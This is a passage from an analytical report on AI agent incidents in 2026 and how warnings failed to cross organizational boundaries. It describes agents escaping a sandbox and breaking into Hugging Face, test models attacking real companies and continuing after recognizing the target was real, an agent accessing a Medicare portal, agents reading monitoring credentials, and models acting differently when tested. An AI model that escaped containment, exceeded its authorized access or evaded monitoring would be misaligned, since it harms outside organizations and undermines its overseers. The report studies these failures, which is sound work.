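On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that executives at OpenAI had set aside warnings from employees. OpenAI's August reports mention no such warnings. Their significance for this case depends on what the employees said and when. If someone who could have stopped the tests was warned in June that agents were escaping from their sandbox, then much of what happened was a knowing risk rather than a boundary failure. General unease about the pace of work would be weaker evidence, since it can be found at most fast-growing companies.

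California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, after a state investigation opened following the attack (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he considers dangerous.

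California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Ignoring a sign that someone had understood would mean knowingly taking a risk, while missing signs that were scattered among several teams would be a failure at team boundaries.

OpenAI's own timeline makes the escape look foreseeable, since staff had seen agents get around their restrictions before July. It is less clear that anyone should have foreseen a large attack on another company, because the people who responded on 27 June knew only that agents were moving around inside OpenAI's network.

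Bonta also described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP that relays NBC News, says that according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had made only 27 of these cases public. An incident would have been a further warning only if staff knew about it before July, and not if OpenAI discovered it when searching its records afterwards.

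No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had worked extensively and transparently to address misaligned behaviour.

### Who has checked OpenAI's account

Almost everything public about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped confirm OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers.

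METR's review was more independent, but it was about the agents, and OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. Almost all the agent records the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out.

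The review had other limits. The reviewers had about 1,300 very long records to get through and gave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The reviewers say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers affected some drafting and redaction decisions. To OpenAI's credit, it invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. These limits give little reason to doubt the reviewers' broad findings about the agents, but they do mean that no published outside review has covered what the staff saw and decided.

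People in the industry had asked for more openness from the start. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had responded by promising a technical report. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study.

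Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI's summary and METR's review supplied some of the models' reasoning. The employees' reasoning is still missing, and without it no one can choose between the explanations of what happened in May and June. In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

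The earlier disasters left much better evidence about the people involved, such as Valukas's interviews at GM and Boeing's internal messages. Similar evidence about OpenAI could come from whatever the team wrote down in late May, the on-call staff's notes from 27 June, and the approval to resume testing on 7 July. California's lawsuit may make some of these documents public if it gets far enough for the state to demand the company's records.

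## AI incidents that crossed from one organization to another in 2026

The people who missed the early signs at OpenAI worked for the same company. In other incidents that year, the people who needed information worked at a contractor, a victim organization or a government agency, and they had fewer chances to hear it.

### Tests run by a contractor

After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations in six of those runs. All six used test environments from Irregular, an outside testing company.

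In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that this was a simulation with no internet access. But because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the test machines were online. When the models could not reach their fictional targets, some attacked real companies. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

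Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection until July, although the earliest incidents dated from April. It lists precautions that would have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs while they ran. It also says that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it doesn't say which company was supposed to check for an open connection in April.

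The tests were assumed to be isolated, but nobody checked, as with Boeing's four-second assumption. Two of Anthropic's other decisions depended on that isolation, so one open connection undermined both. Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring it puts on its public products, which it says is safe only when a test is properly contained. It also told the models they were offline, which gave them less reason to hold back when they came across real systems.

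Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is partly convincing, since the models had false information about where they were. One, an internal research model, stopped after it worked out that its target was real. But Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that puts less blame on its models.

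On 5 August, Meta disclosed a similar case, in which one of its models hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. A spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation" (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The model also changed the victim's internal systems, according to Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

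Meta's statement explains who set up the connection wrongly, but not who should have checked it before the test began. In a letter that August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta about its own part, including how it contained its models, detected unusual activity and authorized tests with reduced safeguards. Irregular stressed that the problem was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", as reported in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That description fits an open connection, but an open connection is much easier to find than an unknown software flaw, so the missing check is harder to excuse.

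Using the same contractor also exposed several developers to the same mistake. *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same problem in its evaluation environment caused both the Meta incident and the earlier ones. A developer who had noticed the open connection in the spring could have warned the others through Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular about its cases on 27 July, nine days before Meta's statement, but it is unclear whether Irregular then alerted Meta or Meta found its case independently.

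Three days after it had identified all the incidents, Anthropic tried to tell all three affected organizations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the break-in.

### A safety filter that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems but had trouble analysing it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), investigators wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which included large amounts of text containing real attack commands.

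Hugging Face did not name the models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

An attacker and an investigator might paste the same commands into a model, the attacker to ask how to improve them and the investigator to ask what the commands did. A filter that sees only the text cannot reliably tell the two apart, because most of the text is the same and an attacker could pretend to be an investigator. Making the filter stricter about attack commands will also block more investigators. To let investigators through safely, the provider needs to know who is asking, which is hard to establish during an attack unless the provider and the investigator's organization have arranged it beforehand.

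This is an example of what Heath and Staudenmayer call component focus. A team that improves a filter can count the suspicious requests it blocks, but it may never hear that the filter delayed an investigation at another company. The attacking agents were running with some of their safeguards off. Hugging Face didn't know this when it published its disclosure on 16 July, and it suggested that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one that anyone could download.

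The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is *open-weight*, meaning that people can download it and run it on their own machines, so no outside provider's filter could block the work. This also kept the attack data and stolen logins inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI confirmed in its first announcement that Hugging Face was already using open-source models for this work when OpenAI's staff made contact.

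The filters appear to have done little damage in this case, but Hugging Face hosts AI models and had the staff and hardware to run one itself, which a hospital under attack might not have. Hugging Face advised other organizations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. One blocked investigation is poor evidence that the filters do more harm than good, since they may also have stopped real attackers.

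### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the restrictions on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

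OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. The breach had gone unnoticed for about eight weeks. OpenAI told the Australian government about four weeks later, on 10 September.

The report travelled slowly inside the government as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs its path from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November:

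| Date in September 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public |
| 11 | The agency's security staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in what they called a "daily sweep" of the inbox |
| 15 | They confirmed the weakness, rated the incident's impact as low, informed the country's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline |
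| 17 | The agency's security chief briefed advisers to the minister responsible |
| 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |

On 19 September someone from the minister's office asked the security chief, Garrett McDonald, whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had been working to have the problem "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". He offered to contact the institute the following week. The minister's representative suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

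The security team sensibly closed the hole first, but someone could still have phoned the institute on 11 September. Its staff might have asked questions that a security team would not, such as what else the agent had tried to reach. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said that staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties". This plausibly explains the choice of inbox. OpenAI's security staff wrote to the agency's security staff, and the information reached people who could repair the website, but it took longer to reach anyone who could speak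 for the government or demand answers from OpenAI.

Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving a warning, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thought it was "better to inform even with partial information". Waiting four weeks is hard to justify when the other organization does not know it has been breached and could help establish the facts, even though a vague warning can send an organization looking for a problem it does not have. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

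OpenAI reported a later breach, involving the New South Wales government, within 48 hours. Kwon attributed the speed to new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model uses the internet in a way it should not. The quick report was therefore due partly to better detection and partly to the new willingness to report early.

On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the incident. He told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The actual recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government did not release the findings, so the public cannot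 see what the review concluded about the agencies' own delays.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government also plans a new regulator, some protection from penalties for companies that report on time, and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Like the NSA in January 2000, the police were waiting for a request, even though the prime minister had announced the breach at a press conference.

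### Who has to report an incident, and how fast

Australia had no specific duty to report AI incidents in early December 2026. Some other governments did, or soon would. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, set out the main rules, which apply to developers of the most advanced models:

| Law | What developers must report | To whom, and how fast | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | Yes |
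| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, an authority such as the police within 24 hours | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents as in California | The state, within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | The state, within 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |

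The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also sets more exact deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

These deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet that threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it so far. New York's shorter deadline will not affect such cases.

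OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the intrusion. As Fischer and Presta explain, the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidance is not binding.

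No US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI incidents that affect other organizations. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, which was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. In Britain, a parliamentary committee discussed mandatory incident reporting in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in a chapter on gaps in the country's rules.

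Even a broad reporting duty with a short deadline would have helped only partly in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August. If a 72-hour limit had applied from that date, a report would have been due almost four weeks before the email to Services Australia. The limit would not have shortened the first eight weeks, when nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything to report. The report might also have gone to the wrong government, because the US state laws direct reports to state authorities. A report to California would have helped Australia only if someone in California had passed it on.

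GovAI recommends extending the reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This might have covered what OpenAI's responders found on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It would also produce many more reports, and a regulator would need people who could recognize the important ones. NHTSA, for example, had the Wisconsin trooper's explanation of the Cobalt crash in its files for more than six years before GM recalled the cars.

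## Which mechanisms recur in AI risk work, and where the comparison fails

The sighting at OpenAI in late May 2026 resembles the CIA's discovery of Mihdhar's visa. In both cases, some people learned something that others later needed but did not have. Such resemblances are easy to find after a harm has occurred, but we need records from the time to tell whether they explain it. For AI, those records are good for some of the six mechanisms and almost nonexistent for others.

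OpenAI's reports and the Australian emails document cases in which teams inside a company, or offices inside a government, missed signals that others nearby had. The evidence does not show that whole research communities neglect a risk because each assumes that another covers it, as would happen if alignment researchers expected security engineers to deal with agents that escape and security engineers expected the reverse. Either claim could be true without the other.

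### Grading the six mechanisms

In the grades below, *documented* means published records, or statements by the people involved, show the mechanism at work. *Partly documented* means records show some of it and the rest is inference. *Only argued* means the mechanism is plausible but no public record shows it.

Failure to pass on information is the easiest mechanism to prove. It requires evidence that one group had a fact, that another needed it, and that it did not arrive in time. The CIA's cables provide this evidence for the visa. The Australian emails provide it for the eight days when Services Australia's security staff knew of the Medicare breach and the AI Safety Institute did not. The OpenAI sighting is less useful here because it is unclear what kind of team saw the message board.

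Demonstrating structural secrecy requires successive versions of a report. Those survive for Challenger, so a reader can find the briefing at which the temperature finding disappeared. At OpenAI, the leaders of the 5 July response had not grasped what responders found on 27 June, but no successive versions of that finding are public. Both groups belonged to incident response, so the episode provides little evidence about the boundary between alignment and security.

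Misclassification requires a label, a decision that followed from it, and some reason to think that another group would have decided differently. GM's treatment of the ignition switch meets all three conditions, but the AI record meets only the first two. OpenAI opened a security incident in July and concluded in August that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In Australia, staff on both sides treated the Medicare breach as a technical matter and wrote to their technical counterparts. But no one has shown what alignment researchers would have done in either case. They might have asked better questions and still agreed to restart the tests.

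Unchecked assumptions also occur in AI risk work. By its own account, Anthropic ran models with fewer safeguards because it believed, without checking, that tests by its contractor, Irregular, were isolated. The assumption crossed specialities as well as organizations, because a decision about how to run a model depended on a fact about a network.

Diffusion of responsibility is hard to establish because it concerns motive. Someone must have known of a problem, known that others could act, and done less for that reason. The evidence for this is weak even in the case of the radar crew over Iraq. It is stronger at GM, where employees had a gesture for leaving responsibility to others. Nothing published about the AI incidents shows a person holding back because a colleague might act. Anthropic says that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, but perhaps neither thought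 to do so.

Practical drift occurs when units gradually depart from a shared rule. OpenAI reports that its limits on network access varied between research workloads because some tasks needed web pages or software packages. It also gave many workloads the same login to the server that supplied those packages. Somebody chose these arrangements, but OpenAI has not published a history of its settings, which would be needed to show that teams had drifted from a common rule.

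| Mechanism | Clearest earlier case | AI record | Boundary in the AI record | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information not passed on | Mihdhar's visa | Medicare breach; late-May sighting at OpenAI | Government security staff and AI Safety Institute; unclear at OpenAI | Documented |
| Structural secrecy | Temperature finding before Challenger | What responders learned on 27 June and leaders did not know on 5 July | Within incident response | Partly documented |
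| Misclassification | GM's "customer convenience" label | Hugging Face intrusion and Medicare breach handled as security matters | Security and alignment; security and policy | Partly documented |
| Unchecked assumption | Pilots' reaction time on the 737 MAX | Isolation of Anthropic's tests | Developer and contractor | Documented |
| Diffusion of responsibility | GM's committees | Nothing that shows motive | None established | Only argued |
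| Practical drift | Helicopters and fighters over Iraq | Differing network limits, with no history of how they arose | None established | Only argued |

These grades measure the published evidence, and better records could raise any of them. For now, the Medicare emails are the only detailed record of information failing to pass between security staff and an institute whose job is AI risk.

### Do research communities rely on one another?

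A survey could test the claim about research communities fairly directly, whereas the evidence usually offered for it is much less direct. Researchers in each field would see a list of risks and mark those their own field covers and those they expect another field to cover. Any risk that every field expected another to cover would be a gap.

The co-authorship study found that AI safety and ethics researchers mostly publish within their own field, but people can ignore each other's papers without assuming anything about what is in them. When the US National Science Foundation excluded security research from its safety programme, DARPA was funding that research separately, so the exclusion did not leave a gap.

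A newer example is the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes. It excludes AI policy research, but a note sorts its technical priorities by policy area, and some contributors work at policy organizations such as GovAI. It also lists shared incident reporting and the safety of developers' own organizations among the needs that recur in every area. When a subject is openly declared out of scope, readers know to look for it elsewhere, which is less worrying than nobody mentioning it because everyone thought someone else had dealt with it.

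In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the harsher charge that researchers concerned with existential risk from AI ignore the lessons of safety science. They quote a 2024 study which found that this community had settled on "a narrow set of technical solutions". If they are right, the community is neglecting other people's work, which is a different problem from relying on it too much. The claim about mutual reliance is still supported only by argument.

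### What Vaughan's second shuttle case adds

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank at launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had struck the shuttle on every earlier mission, and NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair after landing. Engineers asked for satellite images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers turned down the request.

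In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) describes how her explanation of the Challenger accident came to be applied to Columbia. She defines an analogy as a correspondence in some respects between things that otherwise differ, and says that how far they correspond is an empirical question. She sorted what was known about both accidents into three levels (the political and budgetary environment, the organization, and the decisions themselves) and looked for differences as well as similarities.

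Diane Vaughan found differences between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, even though both happened at NASA, 17 years apart. NASA had classed damage to the heat-resistant tiles as a maintenance matter before any shuttle flew, so in Columbia's case the deviance was normal from the start rather than gradually becoming so. The Columbia investigators also listed among the causes an informal chain of command outside the agency's rules, which had played no part in Challenger. If two accidents in the same programme differ this much, we should expect many more differences between NASA and an AI company.

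Vaughan also reports a comparison that the other cases lack. The investigators studied technical problems that arose at NASA in the same period and under the same conditions, but that led managers to halt launches until engineers had fixed them. The agency's structure and budget therefore can't fully explain how it handled the foam. OpenAI's record allows a similar but very small comparison. Its responders let the test continue on 27 June but took the server offline on 5 July, after an outage and clear signs of an intrusion. People may investigate an outage more thoroughly than strange behaviour that doesn't interrupt their work. One pair of events can't establish this, but a researcher with OpenAI's incident files could test it on many more.

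Her account also gives a reason to distrust analogies that catch on quickly. Terms such as "normalization of deviance" spread through the press within weeks, but the evidence and qualifications behind them did not. Nobody who wrote to her disagreed with her, though she recognized that most of them were critics of NASA. By the end she was on the investigators' payroll, and no competing theory of NASA's part in the accident had entered public debate. The term describes gradual acceptance, so applying it to an AI company requires evidence of a series of decisions, not just one case in which the company saw a warning sign and carried on. OpenAI has published only a few sightings from about six weeks.

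### Selection and hindsight

The five earlier cases are in this comparison because they ended badly. Officials investigate disasters, but when a warning reaches the right person in time, the only record is usually a closed ticket. Finding the same fault in every disaster therefore does not show how dangerous the fault is.

To tell whether a fault found in every disaster predicts disaster, we also need to know how often it occurred in projects that ended safely. Suppose 10 of 100 risky projects end in disaster, and in all 10 somebody failed to pass on a warning. If the same fault occurred in 81 of the 90 safe projects, then 10 of the 91 projects with the fault ended in disaster, or 11 per cent, which is hardly more than the 10 per cent for all projects. If it occurred in only 9 of the safe projects, then 10 of the 19 projects with the fault ended in disaster, or 53 per cent.

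The cases include a few successes. Agencies shared intelligence freely before the millennium, the F-16 squadron got the helicopters' schedules, and an off-duty pilot saved a Lion Air flight the day before the crash. These successes show that people can get information across a boundary when they have a pressing reason to, but there are too few of them, and they are too closely tied to the failures that followed, to show how often people do.

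Organizations with good safety records are also hard to learn from. Kroll and colleagues point out that although an accident proves something was unsafe, a period without accidents doesn't prove that everything was safe. An AI company that has reported no escapes may have good containment or poor detection. Judged by the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have looked safe in early August, because nobody had noticed that the breach had already happened.

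Hindsight distorts the comparison in another way. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew an outcome judged it more likely than those who didn't. People who read or write disaster reports are in the same position. OpenAI used the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" when it described the signals it had missed.

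One defence is to count only what people wrote down before the harm. Boisjoly's memo of July 1985, the Wisconsin trooper's report and Boeing's record of the 2012 simulator session all qualify. The responders' findings of 27 June probably do too, although OpenAI has only summarized them. The late-May sighting is weaker evidence because the only public description dates from August, when OpenAI knew what the message board had led to.

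OpenAI has not published how often the tool that detected the scanning on 27 June raised false alarms. The advice to continue is much easier to defend if the tool raised hundreds a week than if it raised two.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Some researchers doubt that better organization can prevent such failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot follow. The systems are also *tightly coupled*, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

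From the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organizations that seemed to be counterexamples to Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, for example, ran dangerous operations for years with few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small errors, and a habit of letting the person who knew most decide, whatever their rank.

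Sagan compared the two theories in his study of US nuclear weapons. None had ever exploded by accident, but he found many close calls and concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth. Kroll and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement is about whether added controls reduce risk or only add complexity. They agree with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Leveson prefers to redesign the system to remove the hazard, because that reduces both risk and complexity.

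Perrow's theory fits most of the earlier cases badly. The CIA had twenty months to put Mihdhar on a watchlist and GM had about ten years to recall its cars, so neither system was tightly coupled. Perrow did not regard Challenger as a normal accident, since people had known about the faulty part for years. The Black Hawk shootdown fits better because many small departures from the rules, each harmless by itself, combined within minutes.

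The events at OpenAI only partly fit Perrow's account. Agents first built their message board with a login that OpenAI had given them for fetching software, and according to OpenAI they did not need to exploit any flaw. Every component worked as designed, and the danger came from the combination, as Perrow would expect. But the coupling was loose by his standards. Three days passed between the agents' escape on 8 July and the break-in at Hugging Face, which was long enough for people to intervene if they had been watching.

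Research on high reliability may also transfer poorly because a carrier crew practises the same landings thousands of times with aircraft that change slowly, while an AI developer may test a new model every few weeks. Kroll and colleagues answer this sort of objection by pointing to large internet platforms, which change constantly and still keep their services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering. Its central tool is an error budget, an agreed amount of downtime. A team that has used up its budget has to delay new features.

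The example shows that software can change quickly and still be managed with discipline. It gives less reason for confidence about agents, because an outage is visible at once and costs the platform money, while an agent that breaks into another organization's website has no consequences for its developer until somebody notices. The paper concedes that the method depends on leaders committing to it in advance, and that it accepts some failure, whereas safety work tries to rule out defined harms.

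### Schedule and commercial pressure

Boundaries may matter less than the cases suggest. A rival view is that organizations cause harm because they are in a hurry or want to make money, and that their internal divisions mainly determine who can claim ignorance afterwards. Kroll and colleagues lean this way, arguing that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. At Chernobyl, for instance, operators postponed a safety test until late at night so that the reactor could keep supplying factories trying to meet their quotas.

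Their account of Silicon Valley Bank is a purer example. The bank's risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would badly hurt its bonds, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen and the bank collapsed. The people responsible for understanding this risk had found it themselves, so no boundary kept it from them.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about someone who has both the information and the authority to act. That person should act if a boundary was the problem, but will probably carry on as before if the problem was pressure.

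By this test, the failure to find Mihdhar was mostly a boundary failure. No product or deadline was at stake, and Mary, the FBI analyst, began the watchlisting within days of understanding the cables. The Black Hawk shootdown was also mostly a boundary failure, although rivalry between squadrons may have hurried the pilots. Pressure better explains why Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' recommendation the night before Challenger's launch, because they had heard every argument. Cost may explain why GM neglected the stalls, but not why it failed to see that they disabled the airbags.

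Kroll and colleagues list the 737 MAX as a case of bad incentives. That description fits Boeing's campaign to avoid simulator training better than the design of the software; the chief project engineer said he did not know how the software worked.

The test gives no clear answer for OpenAI. The responders of 27 June had much of the information, but how much authority they had is uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was pausing some model work and delaying the release of its Astra model while it reconsidered its safety practices. So its leaders could accept a costly delay once they were informed, which favours the boundary explanation. But by then Hugging Face, the public and several state attorneys general also knew, so the delay is weak evidence of what the same leaders would have done in June.

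Pressure may have contributed to these failures even though the published reports contain little sign of it. When Vaughan testified about Columbia in April 2003, she had found no evidence that the schedule had directly affected the decisions about the foam. A field investigator found that evidence in the summer, and Vaughan included it in her final analysis. She also treats pressure and structure as parts of one causal chain, in which NASA's budgets and political promises changed how the agency was organized and what its staff took for granted, which then affected how they judged risk. If AI companies work the same way, a tight release schedule could determine who attends a review or how long responders have to write up an alert. Pressure would then cause some of the boundary failures, and better ways to communicate would stop helping when the next deadline came.

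### Where the comparison fails

The groups in the older cases each had a common superior: the CIA and the FBI answered to the president, NASA's centres to one administrator, and the Army and Air Force crews over Iraq to one commander. Teams within an AI company also have a common superior, so these cases are a fair guide to what happens between them. The comparison works poorly for alignment, security and policy as fields, because their members work for rival companies, universities and governments in many countries. Nobody can order those fields to share a warning or name an owner for a risk that falls between them. Bengio and colleagues describe responsibility for AI agents as spread over developers, the businesses that use the agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and conclude that none of these can make agents safe alone.

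A second difference is that the system under test can act, whereas an O-ring did not change its behaviour when engineers inspected it. After OpenAI repaired its server, agents found another way out, and some later read stored secrets that, according to Axios, included credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so a record of safe behaviour is weaker evidence when the model can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that a Claude model remarked so often on being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.

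The 9/11 case may be the best guide to AI risk work because it is the only earlier case with an adversary who adapted. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed worried about Mihdhar's trips and could have replaced him. In the other cases, a correct repair would have kept working because no adversary was there to work around it.

The agents also communicated with each other more readily than the staff did. Within a day of the first note, other agents were finding similar notes. The organizational theories describe people who divide up work and fail to integrate it. They barely cover cases where other workers are part of the hazard and share what they learn.

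Finally, the evidence about AI comes largely from the companies. The Rogers Commission and the 9/11 Commission could demand documents and question witnesses, whereas OpenAI chose which days its outside reviewers examined, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. That could change. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

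### What the 2026 papers say about transferring the lessons

Kroll and colleagues make the fullest case that the old lessons apply, arguing that AI is not so new that safety has to be reinvented for it. They see safety as a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machines, and think developers are wrong to treat a good test score as proof of it. They criticize alignment on the same grounds, because they regard it as an improvement to one component of that system.

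The events of July support part of this. Much depended on things outside the model, such as a shared login, missing monitors and an uncertain rule about who could stop a run. But the paper also declines to discuss risk "from AI", a position that is harder to defend after 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack although they recognized that it was outside their task. What the model was trying to do was one of the causes, so an analysis needs to cover it along with the conditions outside the model.

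The paper is also stronger on old disasters than on AI companies. For example, it says that safety reviews at AI developers cannot veto a release, but cites no company's records as evidence. It is more careful about remedies. It calls it an open empirical question whether documenting datasets and models improves safety at all, and warns that such paperwork can become a ritual.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual paper with no new data, names fragmented responsibility as one of several possible causes of an AI catastrophe, separate from a misaligned system acting alone. It also argues that evidence for one step in a chain of events is not evidence for the whole chain. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that warnings can fail to reach the people who need them, but much weaker evidence that such a failure would end in a catastrophe. That would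 also require the harm to spread, attempts to stop it to fail, and recovery to be impossible.

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues also draw on other industries, but more optimistically. They point out that Boeing and Airbus compete but cooperate on safety information, and suggest that AI developers could do the same. In the 737 MAX case, however, this cooperation did not get a simulator result from Boeing to its own regulator. They also conclude that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that developers will not reliably use those methods without stronger incentives and accountability, which is closer to the evidence from the earlier cases. For example, checking a test machine for an open internet connection required no new research.

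## What reorganization achieved, and what is being tried for AI

AI companies are now trying two remedies that the US government tried after earlier disasters. The government created a central hub for intelligence on terrorism after the attacks of 2001, and NASA set up a separate safety office after the loss of Challenger. Both arrangements later had serious failures, and investigators recorded what went wrong.

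### A central hub for terrorism intelligence

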